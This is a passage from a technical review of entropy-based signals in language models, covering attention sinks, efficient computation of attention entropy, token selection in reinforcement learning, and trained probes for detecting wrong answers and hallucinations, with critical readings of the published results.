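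The paper also cites two other 2026 studies as evidence against judging a response by entropy at single positions. It reports that Xi Wang and colleagues found the entropy of tokens within the reasoning uninformative and preferred the entropy of the answer's first token. It also reports that Xiong and colleagues found that a reward based on the trend of entropy worked better than one based on each token separately. Both findings agree with the evidence above, but they are second-hand here. The compression experiments do not test them, because those experiments measure which text a model needs in order to answer, not whether the response was going well.

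### The measures with support

Falling answer entropy has the strongest evidence as a sign of progress, though that evidence is limited. In tuned Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, the right answer usually becomes more likely as answer entropy falls, provided the problem is within the model's ability. In base models outside the Qwen family, the right answer often becomes less likely. For reasoning models on maths, there is some evidence for a downward trend in token entropy across steps as a sign of progress, and more for smooth change between steps, though the role of length is unresolved. The level of token entropy is a poor guide to which of several responses to the same problem is right. There is no convincing separate evidence that drops in entropy between neighbouring tokens indicate progress.

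Nearly all of this evidence comes from frozen models. *ERR+* and *ACPO* did train policies, but neither separates the effect of the entropy signal from the effects of their other changes.

The two-answer example shows that the meaning of a fall in entropy depends on the policy's chance of solving the problem. GRPO already provides an estimate of that chance: the share of other responses that were correct. An auxiliary model given both the entropy and this estimate could learn to treat the same fall as a good sign on an easy problem and a bad sign on a hard one, which a fixed formula based on entropy alone cannot do.

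## What attention entropy measures

Attention entropy describes how widely the policy spreads its attention over existing text, so it could give an auxiliary model information that token entropy and answer entropy don't. But to get one number per token, a developer has to choose which heads, layers and positions to include, and those choices can change the number a great deal even when the attention stays the same.

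### From many heads to one number

LLaMA 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025, *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*). It therefore computes 1,024 attention distributions at every position, or about five million for a 5,000-token response.

*Not All Tokens Learn Alike* takes one layer, averages the weights over its heads and computes the entropy of the average. Suppose 32 heads each put all their weight on one token, and no two heads choose the same one. Each head has an entropy of 0. The average gives 1/32 to each of 32 tokens, and its entropy is $\ln 32$, or 3.47 nats. For $M$ heads with weights $a^{(h)}$ and average $\bar a$, the entropy of the average always splits into two parts:

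$$H(\bar a) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_h H(a^{(h)}) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_h D_{\text{KL}}\big(a^{(h)} \,\|\, \bar a\big)$$

The first sum is the average breadth of attention within a head. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between distributions, to measure how far the heads differ from their average, and it can reach $\ln M$. In the example, all 3.47 nats come from differences between heads. If all 32 heads instead spread their weight evenly over the same 32 tokens, the average again has 3.47 nats, but all of it comes from breadth within the heads. A layer whose heads attend narrowly to different tokens can therefore get the same score as a layer whose heads all attend broadly. An auxiliary model could take the two parts as separate inputs, but a formula that starts from averaged weights combines them.

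Text length also affects the normalized score. Equal attention to 8 positions has an entropy of $\ln 8$, or 2.08 nats. The usual division by $\log N_t$ turns this into 0.30 when the head can attend to 1,000 positions and 0.23 when it can attend to 10,000. The division therefore overcorrects for a head that attends to a fixed number of positions, and its score falls as the response gets longer.

Dividing by $\log N_t$ tends to make early tokens look diffuse and late ones concentrated, even if each draws on the same number of positions. This matters when a rule ranks the tokens of one response against each other. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* reports high normalised entropy at the start of an example response and attributes it to the model setting up the problem, but the division could produce some of that pattern. The paper also reports that tokens with low normalised entropy attended slightly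 further back than tokens with high normalised entropy, while raw entropy gave the opposite result. It attributes part of the raw result to text length, but length could also affect the normalised result, since late tokens have more text behind them.

### Attention sinks

Many heads put most of their attention on a token that is irrelevant to the problem. At many positions, no token matches the content a head responds to, but its attention weights must still sum to one. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) summarises the usual explanation, which is that the weight goes to early tokens because every later position can attend to them.

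Barbero and colleagues measured how much attention each head gave the first token across 170 prompts. In LLaMA 3.1 8B, 46 percent of heads gave it an average weight of at least 0.8. The share was 73 percent in the 70B model and 78 percent in the 405B model.

An attention head can put a large weight on the first token and still take little information from it. The head multiplies each weight by a value vector, which holds the information available from that position, and the first token's value vector tends to be very short. Attending to the first token therefore adds almost nothing to the head's output, so the head can be effectively inactive at positions where it isn't needed. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Google's Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe and to the first token otherwise. The head's entropy is low both when it detects an apostrophe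 and when it is inactive.

If a sink takes a share $m$ of the weight, the entropy is

$$H = h(m) + (1-m)\,H_{\text{rest}}, \qquad h(m) = -m\log m-(1-m)\log(1-m)$$

where $H_{\text{rest}}$ is the entropy of the other weights after rescaling them to sum to one. Suppose the sink takes 90 percent and the rest is spread evenly over 100 positions. The entropy is 0.79 nats. Without the sink it is $\ln 100$, or 4.61.

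In a head with a strong sink, attention entropy mostly measures how much weight the sink receives. When the sink receives 90 percent of the attention and 100 other positions share the rest equally, the entropy is 0.79 nats. If the sink's share falls to 80 percent and the other 100 positions still share the rest equally, the entropy rises to 1.42 nats. If the sink keeps its 90 percent but only 50 positions share the rest, the entropy falls only to 0.72 nats.

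Sinks also make entropy depend on the layer. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) finds that in Llama-2-7B, the first token receives little attention in the earliest layers, then suddenly much more around layer 2, where its internal vector also becomes very long. Sinks also depend on model design. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) describes gated designs that let a head suppress its own output directly, so it relies less on a sink. Equal entropies in a gated and an ungated model may therefore reflect different behaviour.

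### Removing the sink

*Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2025) removes the attention sink before computing entropy. Its method estimates how confident a frozen model is in an answer that follows long reasoning. The method finds the earlier tokens that the answer tokens attended to most, then repeats this step from those tokens until it reaches the prompt.

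At each step, the method sets the first token's weight to zero, scales down the weights on the most recent tokens and rescales the weights to sum to one. It then computes each head's entropy, keeps the heads with the lowest values and, for each position, takes the largest weight among those heads. The entropy of an idle head like the one above rises from 0.79 to 4.61 nats, so the method discards that head but keeps one that concentrates on a single relevant token, because its entropy stays low.

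Rescaling hides how little attention was left. If the sink took 99.9 percent, the remaining 0.1 percent becomes a full distribution that counts as much as any other head's. Giving an auxiliary model $m$ and $H_{\text{rest}}$ as separate inputs could avoid this.

Tokens other than the first can also be sinks. Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, ran 500 written solutions to competition problems through models from 11 families. In some of the models, tokens with little meaning of their own, such as line breaks and single digits, became sinks partway through the network. These secondary sinks can occur anywhere in a response, take less attention than the first token, and last for 2 to 22 layers. Wong and colleagues found them by looking for internal vectors that point in almost the same direction as the first token's.

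The number of secondary sinks varies widely between models. In the 500 solutions, Qwen3-8B-Base had 684, all formed at layer 16. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had almost 150,000, or about 300 per solution, and Llama-3.1-8B had none. Zeroing the first token's weight doesn't remove the effect of these sinks. Suppose a head gives 90 percent of its weight to the first token, 9 percent to a line break that acts as a sink, and 1 percent evenly to 100 other positions. With the first token removed, the line break has 90 percent of the remaining weight, and the entropy is 0.79 nats, so the head looks selective.

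*Not All Tokens Learn Alike* computes attention entropy over every visible position, including sinks. Its alternative versions keep only the largest weights or only the first 256 positions, but both still include the sink at the first token. Most of its experiments use layer 20 of Qwen3-8B-Base, four layers after the secondary sinks form. Differences between tokens in these experiments could therefore come partly from how much attention weight goes to sinks.

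### What it costs to compute

Most training code uses fast attention programs such as FlashAttention, which don't return the attention weights. *Fused-Softmax for efficient quantized attention* (2026) explains that FlashAttention processes the scores in small tiles and never writes the full table of weights to the processor's main memory. Storing the full weights for 8,192 tokens would take 134 megabytes per head, or 4.3 gigabytes for a layer of 32 heads, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

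Entropy doesn't need the full table. If $z_j$ is the score that position $j$ has before softmax, then $\log a_j$ is $z_j$ minus the logarithm of softmax's denominator, which gives

$$H = \log\sum_j e^{z_j} - \sum_j a_j z_j$$

FlashAttention already keeps a running total for the first term. *Token Radius Attention for Efficient Video Generation* (2026) adds one for the second, so the program can output the entropy in the same pass. The program stores one extra number per head and position, or about one megabyte for 8,192 tokens and 32 heads.

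*FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026), which computes such features for detecting false statements, also puts entropy among the measures that need no additional attention scores. The weight on the first token needs one recomputed score per position. Given both numbers, a developer can rearrange the earlier formula and get the entropy without the first-token sink at little extra cost:

$$H_{\text{rest}} = \frac{H-h(m)}{1-m}$$

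This shortcut works for each head separately. It doesn't work for the measure in *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, which is the entropy of the weights averaged across heads. That entropy depends on the logarithm of the average, so computing it requires every head's weights at each position. A program can compute those weights in blocks and discard them afterwards, but this takes more work than adding one running total. The form of attention entropy with the most evidence in reinforcement learning therefore takes more computation than the per-head form.

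### Training on a fifth of the tokens

*Not All Tokens Learn Alike* trained Qwen3-8B-Base on maths problems with DAPO. It ranked the tokens in each response by normalised attention entropy and updated the policy on only the lowest fifth, which it calls anchors, or only the highest fifth, which it calls explorers. It recomputed the entropies from the current policy throughout training and used a fixed rule, with no auxiliary model. The scores below are percentages of correct answers, averaged over repeated runs.

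| Tokens used in updates | AIME | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5.83 | 34.24 | 25.69 | 71.80 | 34.39 |
| Random 20% | 8.12 | 32.83 | 22.94 | 70.91 | 33.70 |
| Highest 20% by token entropy | 1.84 | 33.67 | 27.47 | 74.41 | 34.35 |
| Lowest 20% by attention entropy | 5.60 | 30.47 | 24.39 | 66.43 | 31.72 |
| Highest 20% by attention entropy, all eight runs | 4.62 | 20.18 | 16.82 | 46.79 | 22.10 |
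| Highest 20% by attention entropy, three surviving runs | 12.31 | 37.18 | 22.73 | 70.98 | 35.80 |

Training on a random fifth of the tokens worked almost as well as training on all of them. Training on the fifth with the lowest attention entropy never collapsed, but it did worse than the random fifth. The researchers write that it fell behind most clearly on AIME, although AIME has the smallest gap in their published scores.

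Training on the highest fifth of tokens collapsed in five of eight runs. Responses became very short, their length fluctuated widely, or the reasoning got worse after an early improvement. The first signs appeared after about 22 steps on average. The three runs that didn't collapse scored 12.31 on AIME, more than double the 5.83 from training on all tokens.

That comparison is unfair because it sets the survivors, which the researchers could identify only by how their training turned out, against the average of every ordinary run. Across all eight runs the AIME average is 4.62, which is below 5.83, and the arithmetic implies that the collapsed runs scored almost zero. The researchers accept this and present the survivors only as a sign that diffuse-attention tokens may contain something useful for hard problems. Even that sign is a gap of only about two problems out of 30. The published figures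 for the other three benchmarks are also inconsistent. The survivors average 46.13 in one place, above the 43.91 from training on all tokens, but 43.63 according to the scores in the table above.

The researchers tested whether large updates caused the collapses. They had divided the loss by the number of selected tokens, which makes each token's update about five times larger than dividing by the full length of the response. When they repeated the runs with the smaller updates, training on tokens with concentrated attention remained stable. Models trained on tokens with diffuse attention learned little and often still ended up producing very short responses. Update size therefore affects how the training fails, but doesn't explain why it fails only on tokens with diffuse attention.

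They also compared the direction of each group's update with that of the update from all tokens. The update from a random fifth of the tokens was the closest match. The concentrated group's update was fairly well aligned at first, with a cosine similarity of about 0.7, but became less aligned later. The diffuse group produced large updates whose direction kept changing. This is consistent with the collapses, but it doesn't establish whether they were caused by diffuse attention itself or by something else those tokens have in common.

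### Breadth of support

Attention entropy and token entropy were only weakly correlated (−0.19) across 97,995 response tokens, so a linear relationship accounts for less than 4 percent of the variation. Words such as "Wait", "Maybe" and "Since" often had high token entropy (an uncertain next-token distribution) but low attention entropy (concentrated attention). Words such as "divide" and "minus" often showed the opposite pattern. Parts of formulas, such as the commands for fractions and square roots, were often high on both.

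The researchers interpret attention entropy as the breadth of a token's contextual support, meaning how many earlier positions the model draws on at that point. They reject reading it as a measure of difficulty or importance, and they distinguish it from uncertainty about the next token. A model can be certain of the next word after drawing on thirty earlier positions, or unsure between two words while attending to one line of the problem. In either case, its reasoning may be right or wrong.

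They support this reading by counting how many positions a token needs to reach 50, 70 or 90 percent of its attention. Tokens in the low-entropy group needed fewer positions at every level, under four definitions of attention entropy. This result nearly follows from what entropy means, so it is mainly a check on the calculation. It also doesn't settle the effect of sinks, since a token that gives 90 percent of its attention to a sink reaches all three levels with one position.

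Training on the fifth of tokens with the highest token entropy gave a very different result from training on the fifth with the highest attention entropy. Selecting by token entropy scored 34.35 on average, almost the same as using all tokens, but only 1.84 on AIME. This conflicts with the experiment by Wang and colleagues, in which selecting by token entropy did slightly better than using all tokens on AIME 2024 with Qwen3-8B. They selected tokens across the whole batch, while this experiment selected them within each response. The policies in this experiment were also much weaker, scoring 5.83 on AIME with all tokens, compared with 33.3 for theirs. A strict answer check, which compares the boxed text with the reference answer character by character, may explain some of the difference.

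The researchers tested whether token position could explain the results instead. Training on only the first fifth of each response almost completely failed. Training on only the last fifth did better, but still well below training on all tokens, and its performance declined late in training. Neither run behaved like those trained on tokens selected by attention entropy, so attention entropy doesn't just mark the beginning or end of a response. But a selection can favour later tokens without being one continuous block at the end. A random selection with the same spread of positions would be a better control, and the paper lists one among its configurations but gives no result for it.

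### Weighting tokens by attention entropy

The researchers then kept all the tokens and changed only their weights, which multiply each token's advantage. At the start of training, the token with the lowest attention entropy in the batch has a weight of 1 and the token with the highest has a weight of 0. Other tokens get weights in between. The two extremes gradually swap weights over 80 steps, and at step 40 every token has a weight of 0.5. Each token's entropy comes from the attention row that produced the token, not the row computed after it.

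The table shows the results for different layers and schedules.

| Tokens with most weight | Layer | AIME | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | – | 5.83 | 34.24 | 25.69 | 71.80 | 34.39 |
| Concentrated, then diffuse | 8 | 7.37 | 36.95 | 31.41 | 73.88 | 37.40 |
| Concentrated, then diffuse | 20 | 9.75 | 36.48 | 28.22 | 74.15 | 37.15 |
| Concentrated, then diffuse | 31 | 9.14 | 37.86 | 28.86 | 73.54 | 37.35 |
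| Diffuse, then concentrated | 20 | 3.78 | 38.84 | 29.58 | 75.18 | 36.85 |
| Always concentrated | 20 | 5.78 | 34.18 | 25.80 | 71.23 | 34.25 |
| Always diffuse | 20 | 5.59 | 33.97 | 25.88 | 77.60 | 35.76 |

The best average rose from 34.39 to 37.40. The gain seems to be more than luck, because the lowest of three runs with layer 20 averaged 36.28, while the highest of three ordinary runs averaged 34.85. The same method raised the average from 37.49 to 41.06 for Qwen3-14B-Base and from 30.82 to 34.47 for Qwen2.5-7B.

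The choice of layer made little difference to the average across benchmarks, though each of the three layers did best on different ones. This could mean that the layers identify roughly the same tokens, or that the method doesn't depend much on which tokens it identifies. The researchers suggest measuring the overlap between layers but leave that to later work.

Their explanation is that the policy first needs stable updates from concentrated tokens and can then benefit from the less stable diffuse ones. The reversed schedule, which tests this explanation, scored 36.85, nearly as high as the intended order, and did better than it on every benchmark except AIME. The evidence for the intended order therefore depends on AIME alone, where the six-point difference is again about two problems.

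Since both orders helped, the benefit may come from changing the weights over time more than from what attention entropy measures. A run with the same schedule but the entropies shuffled among the tokens would test this. Zhao and colleagues ran a comparable check on their token-entropy weights, and a random ranking did much worse than the real one. The attention-entropy experiments show that this weighting scheme can help Qwen models, but they include no such run, so they don't show how much the attention signal contributes.

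### Whether attention explains a prediction

Since before large language models became common, researchers have disagreed about whether attention shows what a model relied on. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied small recurrent networks with a single attention layer on tasks such as classifying reviews. The attention weights agreed only weakly with other measures of which words mattered. When Jain and Wallace shuffled the weights or replaced them with very different ones, the predictions often hardly changed.

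Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that a network learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, so replacing those weights one example at a time shows little about the trained model. They trained whole networks to make the same predictions with different attention, which was harder than changing the weights for single examples. They also gave the original weights to a simpler model, and these helped it more than the alternative weights did. They concluded that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on the task and on what someone wants from an explanation.

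Large language models present two difficulties that were mostly absent from those networks. By layer 20, the vector at each position already contains information from many earlier positions, so attention to the word "triangle" may be attention to a summary of the whole sentence. A large attention weight can also have little effect if the value vector it multiplies is short, as with the first token.

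Experiments that change the model or its input give more direct evidence. Barbero and colleagues trained small models, of about 120 million parameters, with a start-of-text marker always in the first position. Removing the marker after training removed the sink and raised the prediction loss from 2.69 to 7.56. Models trained without a fixed marker used whatever token came first as a sink. In Gemma 7B, the effect of changing a single word, such as "greatest" to "best", spread much further through the network when the marker was removed. Barbero and colleagues conclude that sinks keep the layers from mixing the positions too much. A token can therefore receive most of the attention and be essential to the computation without containing any information about the problem.

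Attention to meaningful text also has some causal support, from the experiment in which Liu, Wang and colleagues blocked single reasoning steps. But that experiment concerns the attention a step receives, while attention entropy measures how widely a position spreads its own attention. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* describes its causal evidence as indirect, because its experiments changed which tokens the policy learned from, not how any head attended. Testing the measure itself would require narrowing or broadening a head's attention at chosen positions, leaving its sink unchanged, and checking whether the policy's chance of a correct answer changes.

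## Models trained to read these signals

A fixed rule, such as the one in *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, requires choosing in advance which layer to use, how to combine its heads, and whether broad attention is a good or bad sign. An auxiliary model can learn these choices from labelled examples. Researchers have built several such models, and most detect errors much better than an entropy average does. All of them learned from frozen generators, language models whose parameters stayed fixed, so none of the scores below comes from a policy undergoing reinforcement learning.

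### Uncertainty heads

Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025), in *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question*, trained small networks called uncertainty heads to find false statements in a model's answers. For each token, an uncertainty head receives the attention weights from that token to the $k$ tokens just before it, from every attention head in every layer. It also receives the log-probabilities of the $m$ most likely next tokens. Values of $k$ between 2 and 5 worked best. In a model with 1,024 attention heads, $k=3$ gives 3,072 attention weights per token.

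The inputs are the log-probabilities of the top $m$ tokens and the attention weights on neighbouring tokens, not the entropies themselves. The log-probabilities nearly determine token entropy if those $m$ tokens hold most of the probability. The attention weights don't determine attention entropy, because the rest of a head's attention could be on one distant token or spread over thousands. They also leave out the first token, except near the start of the text, so its attention sink shows up only as low total weight on the neighbouring tokens.

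The head compresses these numbers and marks the tokens that belong to the claim being checked. A small transformer then processes the whole sequence, and a classifier uses the average of its outputs over the claim's tokens to estimate the probability that the claim is false. The head has about 10 million parameters and adds 5 percent to the running time.

Shelmanov and colleagues had the frozen model write biographies, then used GPT-4o to split them into single claims and label each as supported or unsupported. Labelling the responses to 3,300 prompts cost about $100. GPT-4o also labelled the test claims, so if the head learned any of GPT-4o's consistent errors, the test would count them as correct.

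The results here are PR-AUC values, which average precision over all levels of recall. Random guessing gets a PR-AUC equal to the share of positive cases (here, unsupported claims), whereas its AUROC would be 0.5. On biographies written by Mistral 7B, the uncertainty head scored 0.66, compared with 0.42 for mean token entropy and 0.29 for random guessing. The same head also worked on subjects it had not seen in training. On claims about films, for example, it scored 0.47, compared with 0.24 for mean token entropy and 0.10 for random guessing. Another head, trained on English biographies written by Gemma 2 9B, scored 0.54 on Chinese ones, compared with 0.44 for mean token entropy.

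Shelmanov and colleagues also trained heads on other inputs. A head trained on attention weights and log-probabilities scored 0.642 on the validation set, and one trained on hidden states, the network's internal vectors at each token, scored 0.582. A head trained on all three scored only 0.589. Heads trained on hidden states began to overfit after one to three passes over the training data, while those trained on attention sometimes showed no overfitting after ten. The comparison doesn't show how much the attention weights and log-probabilities each contributed.

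### From claims to reasoning steps

In *ReProbe*, several of the same researchers (Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) trained a similar network to judge each step of a mathematical solution. One version takes as input the attention to the five preceding tokens and the largest logits, and another takes the hidden states of all layers. A language model given the correct final answer labelled the steps in about 32,000 solutions. This model was either DeepSeek-R1 or the frozen model that had written the solutions.

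The table gives PR-AUC for finding incorrect steps in Qwen3-8B's output. The two trained probes learned only from maths, using Qwen3-8B's own labels. P(True) is the score from asking the model whether its own text is correct.

| Score | Three maths sets | Five planning and general sets | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.129 | 0.368 | 0.278 |
| Token entropy (maximum) | 0.173 | 0.390 | 0.309 |
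| P(True) | 0.132 | 0.404 | 0.302 |
| Probe of attention and logits | 0.461 | 0.618 | 0.559 |
| Probe of hidden states | 0.498 | 0.667 | 0.604 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.514 | 0.595 | 0.565 |

Token entropy was barely better than chance. On maths, the probes came close to a process reward model several hundred times their size, and outside maths they beat it. Hidden states did better than attention and logits, the reverse of the result for uncertainty heads. The larger training set may have reduced the overfitting, though the tasks and generators also differ. The evidence doesn't yet show that one kind of input is better in general.

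Finding wrong steps is also a different task from choosing a right answer. Ni and colleagues sampled ten solutions per problem from Qwen3-1.7B in thinking mode, in which the model reasons at length before it answers. A single solution was right 52.8 percent of the time. Choosing among the ten with the hidden-state probe, which was trained on thousands of labelled solutions, raised this to 60.6 percent. The entropy score, which needs no training, raised it almost as much, to 60.5 percent. One possible reason is that models in thinking mode often make a mistake and then correct it, so a wrong step may have no effect on the final answer.

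The same gap would matter for a critic, because a step can be valid without changing the chance of a correct final answer. A probe that scores a step after reading it also can't supply that step's baseline, because subtracting the score would remove the step's own credit.

Ni and colleagues point out that each probe works only with the model whose states it was trained on, and they leave adapting probes to fine-tuned versions to future work. But reinforcement learning produces a new version with every update. *ChainUQ* (2026), which combines token-level uncertainty with summaries of the reasoning into one confidence score for the final answer, also keeps the generator fixed.

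### Divergence from uniform attention

A much simpler reader uses attention entropy itself. For each attention head, van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, measures how far the attention is from uniform, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With $N$ visible positions, the uniform distribution gives each a weight of $1/N$, so

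$$D_{\text{KL}}(a\,\|\,\mathcal{U}) = \sum_{j=1}^{N} a_j\log\frac{a_j}{1/N} = \log N+\sum_{j=1}^{N} a_j\log a_j = \log N - H^{\text{att}}$$

The divergence equals the natural log of the number of visible positions minus the attention entropy. If a head spreads its attention evenly over 10 of 1,000 visible positions, its entropy is 2.30 nats and its divergence is 4.61. If it spreads its attention evenly over 10 of 10,000, the entropy is still 2.30 but the divergence is 6.91.

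The method averages the divergence of each head over the tokens of the answer, which gives one number per head. A logistic regression then predicts whether the answer is correct, with a penalty that sets many heads' weights to zero. Substituting the identity above shows what the regression learns. Write $w_h$ for the weight on head $h$, $b$ for the intercept, and a bar for an average over the answer's tokens. The score before the logistic function is

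$$b+\sum_h w_h\left(\overline{\log N}-\bar H_h\right) = b+\Big(\sum_h w_h\Big)\overline{\log N}-\sum_h w_h\bar H_h$$

The model is a regression on each head's attention entropy, plus one term for length. The length term doesn't seem to explain the results on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, because prompt length and answer length alone were nearly useless there.

On three frozen models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, AUROC for correctness was 0.84 to 0.85 on TriviaQA and 0.78 to 0.80 on HotpotQA, whose questions need several facts to answer. It was 0.89 to 0.91 on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, but that result is based on only 216 samples. On grade-school maths problems from GSM8K, AUROC was 0.77 for Llama-3.2-3B, 0.79 for Mistral-7B and 0.95 for Qwen3-4B.

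Those scores don't show whether errors go with broad or narrow attention. The paper's introduction suggests that reliable knowledge comes with concentrated attention and uncertainty with diffuse attention, but the method section says false answers should come with attention highly concentrated on misleading tokens. In the results, divergence tended to be higher in wrong answers, most clearly at the extremes, which favours the method section's account. However, the regression fits a separate positive or negative weight to each head, so a high AUROC is compatible with either account. As van Dijk acknowledges, the signal doesn't reduce to a rule such as "high divergence in this head means a wrong answer". This is a serious problem for a fixed formula, because its sign has to be set in advance.

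It isn't clear that the trained weights would transfer to new tasks either. No head was selected on all four datasets, and the paper leaves training on one dataset and testing on another to later work. Removing the 50 heads with the largest weights and refitting on TriviaQA raised AUROC from 0.858 to 0.872, so on that dataset many different sets of heads work.

In one ablation, attention over the prompt alone, before the model had written anything, predicted correctness on TriviaQA with an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.87 for attention over the answer alone. A good part of the signal may therefore reflect how hard the question is rather than whether this particular answer is right, which matters especially for reinforcement learning.

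A score that depends only on a problem's difficulty can have a high AUROC in such tests. Suppose a model solves one problem 90 percent of the time and another 10 percent of the time, with equally many responses to each. Scoring every response to the first problem 1 and every response to the second 0 gives an AUROC of 0.90 over all responses but 0.5 within each problem. Such a score cannot help GRPO compare responses to the same prompt.

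### Ranking answers to one problem

*HSRM* (Li and Zhu, 2026) trains a hidden-state reward model to make that comparison. The model takes the frozen generator's final-layer vector just before each break between reasoning steps. It projects each vector to 256 numbers, passes the sequence through a two-layer transformer, averages the result over the steps and outputs one score. The model has 2 to 3.4 million parameters, depending on the generator.

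The labels come from checking final answers, with a language model to settle unclear cases. For each training problem, Li and Zhu sampled 64 solutions and trained HSRM to score every correct solution above every incorrect one. The loss is an average over all pairs of a correct solution, with score $s_+$, and an incorrect one, with score $s_-$. Each pair contributes

$$\ln\big(1+\exp(s_- - s_+)\big)$$

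A pair contributes 0.31 to the loss if the correct solution scores one point higher than the incorrect one, and 1.31 if it scores one point lower. Anything that raises all the scores for a problem equally cancels in $s_- - s_+$, so recognising an easy problem does not reduce HSRM's loss. Problems whose solutions are all correct or all incorrect drop out, as they do in GRPO.

In the main test, each auxiliary model chose one of eight solutions. HSRM matched or beat EORM, a 55-million-parameter verifier that reads the solution's text, in 15 of 16 combinations of four Qwen3 generators and four maths benchmarks. It also beat EORM in all six combinations with Llama generators. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a much larger text model, outperformed HSRM on the harder benchmarks, especially AIME.

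The 15 wins are less impressive because small text verifiers trained on this amount of data are weak baselines. On GSM8K with Qwen3-1.7B, a text-only reader about the same size as HSRM had a within-problem AUROC of 0.519, almost chance. Reading only the last hidden state gave 0.691, and reading the state at every step gave 0.714.

Scores that take little compute and need no training came much closer to HSRM's performance. Li and Zhu compared HSRM with the best of several such scores, including mean token entropy, the variance of token entropy, the log-probability of the solution and its length. HSRM won in 12 of the 16 combinations, tied in two and lost in two, with an average lead of only 0.6 percentage points. Li and Zhu picked the best score for each combination after seeing the results, so any single score would have done worse. Mean entropy was the best in two combinations, entropy variance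 in three and log-probability in seven. HSRM's practical advantage is that users don't have to guess which of these scores will work.

The comparison also doesn't show whether HSRM learned something other than uncertainty. The final-layer vector at a position determines the whole next-token distribution and therefore its entropy. A model that reads final-layer hidden states could in principle compute token entropy at every position it reads and combine the values better than a plain average does. To find out, a researcher would have to check whether the model can still tell correct solutions from incorrect ones when their entropy is equal.

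Even models trained on these signals have difficulty ranking solutions to the same problem. Across the four Qwen3 sizes, HSRM's within-problem AUROC was 0.64 to 0.68 on GSM8K and 0.54 to 0.60 on MATH-500. The attention-divergence probe scored 0.77 to 0.95 on GSM8K, but that test used different generators and pooled answers to different problems, so the scores may partly reflect how well the probe separates easy problems from hard ones.

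HSRM transferred from one maths benchmark to another. Trained only on GSM8K or only on MATH-500, it beat EORM on OlympiadBench's harder problems at every generator size. All of these tests were within maths and used the same generator for training and testing, so they provide little evidence of how HSRM performs when the generator changes.

When the generators were in thinking mode, HSRM performed better if it read only the states after the thinking had ended, rather than those of the whole response. On MATH-500, this raised AUROC within problems from 0.67 to 0.88 for Qwen3-4B and from 0.67 to 0.74 for Qwen3-1.7B. Li and Zhu suggest that a state in the middle of the reasoning may reflect a mistake that the generator later corrects.

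In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, an automatic check already determines whether a finished response is right, so a reader adds little at that point. It would help more in the middle of the reasoning, but these results suggest that the hidden states there carry less information about the final answer. HSRM trains on groups of solutions marked right or wrong, which GRPO produces as a by-product, so a developer could retrain such a reader during training without paying for annotation. However, Li and Zhu tested HSRM only on generators that stayed fixed.

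### The HaluEval result

Some of the best published scores for attention entropy come from a single benchmark. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) tested three frozen chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on four datasets. The true and false answers came from the datasets, not the models. Aiersilan ran each answer through the models and recorded their internal states at its last token.

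The study compared four kinds of detector. Two sampled new answers to the question and scored close to chance because they did not take the answer being judged as input. The third was attention entropy, averaged over the heads of a layer, with no training beyond choosing the best of the first, middle and last layers. The fourth was a small probe, trained on each dataset's labels to classify the hidden state of one layer. The table gives the AUROC range across the three models for attention entropy and the linear version of the probe.

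| Dataset | Attention entropy | Linear probe of hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval-QA | 0.87–0.94 | 1.00 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.49–0.60 | 0.90–0.92 |
| FEVER | 0.58–0.69 | 0.92–0.96 |
| Synthetic facts | 0.64–0.77 | 1.00 |

Of the four datasets, only HaluEval-QA puts a passage containing the relevant knowledge before the question. The first layer gave the best result for all three models on HaluEval-QA, but for none of them on the other three datasets. Aiersilan attributes this to attention concentrating on the relevant words when the passage supports the answer and spreading out when it doesn't.

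That may be right, but the first layer can do this only crudely, because it receives the tokens before any layer has combined them into phrases or sentences. Its attention from the last token of the answer depends on that token and on the identity and order of the tokens before it. It can't reflect whether the passage as a whole supports the claim.

The answer format could therefore produce the high score. Suppose true answers are short names copied from the passage and false ones are complete sentences. The last token of a true answer then also occurs in the passage, and a head that attends to identical tokens will concentrate on that occurrence. The last token of a false answer is a full stop, which has no single match in the passage. Entropy would separate the two almost perfectly without measuring truth. A difference in length alone would have a smaller effect, since adding 15 tokens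 to a 150-token text raises the maximum entropy by only 0.10 nats. A fair test would match true and false answers for length, final token and overlap with the passage.

The synthetic dataset comes closest to such a match. Its true and false items share a prompt and differ in one important word, such as "Paris" or "Berlin" as the capital of France. Attention entropy fell to between 0.64 and 0.77 on this dataset. But the dataset also has no passage, so the drop fits Aiersilan's explanation as well.

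The hidden-state probes did far better on the same data, and their performance did not drop as sharply between datasets. This is partly because they are trained and take thousands of numbers as input, while attention entropy is a single untrained number averaged over heads. The regression on separate heads reached about 0.9 on TruthfulQA, where the averaged entropy was near chance, although that study used a multiple-choice format and the models' own answers.

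The probes' scores should also be treated with some caution. A language model wrote the false answers in HaluEval-QA, so a probe that can detect almost any property of the text may be detecting their style rather than their falsehood. The perfect scores on synthetic facts may be partly due to repeated items. The dataset has one true and one false item for each of 78 facts, or 156 items in total, yet the experiments used 400. If items repeat, a random split puts some of them in both the training and the test data. Aiersilan trained and tested each probe on a single dataset and names transfer between datasets as an important next step.

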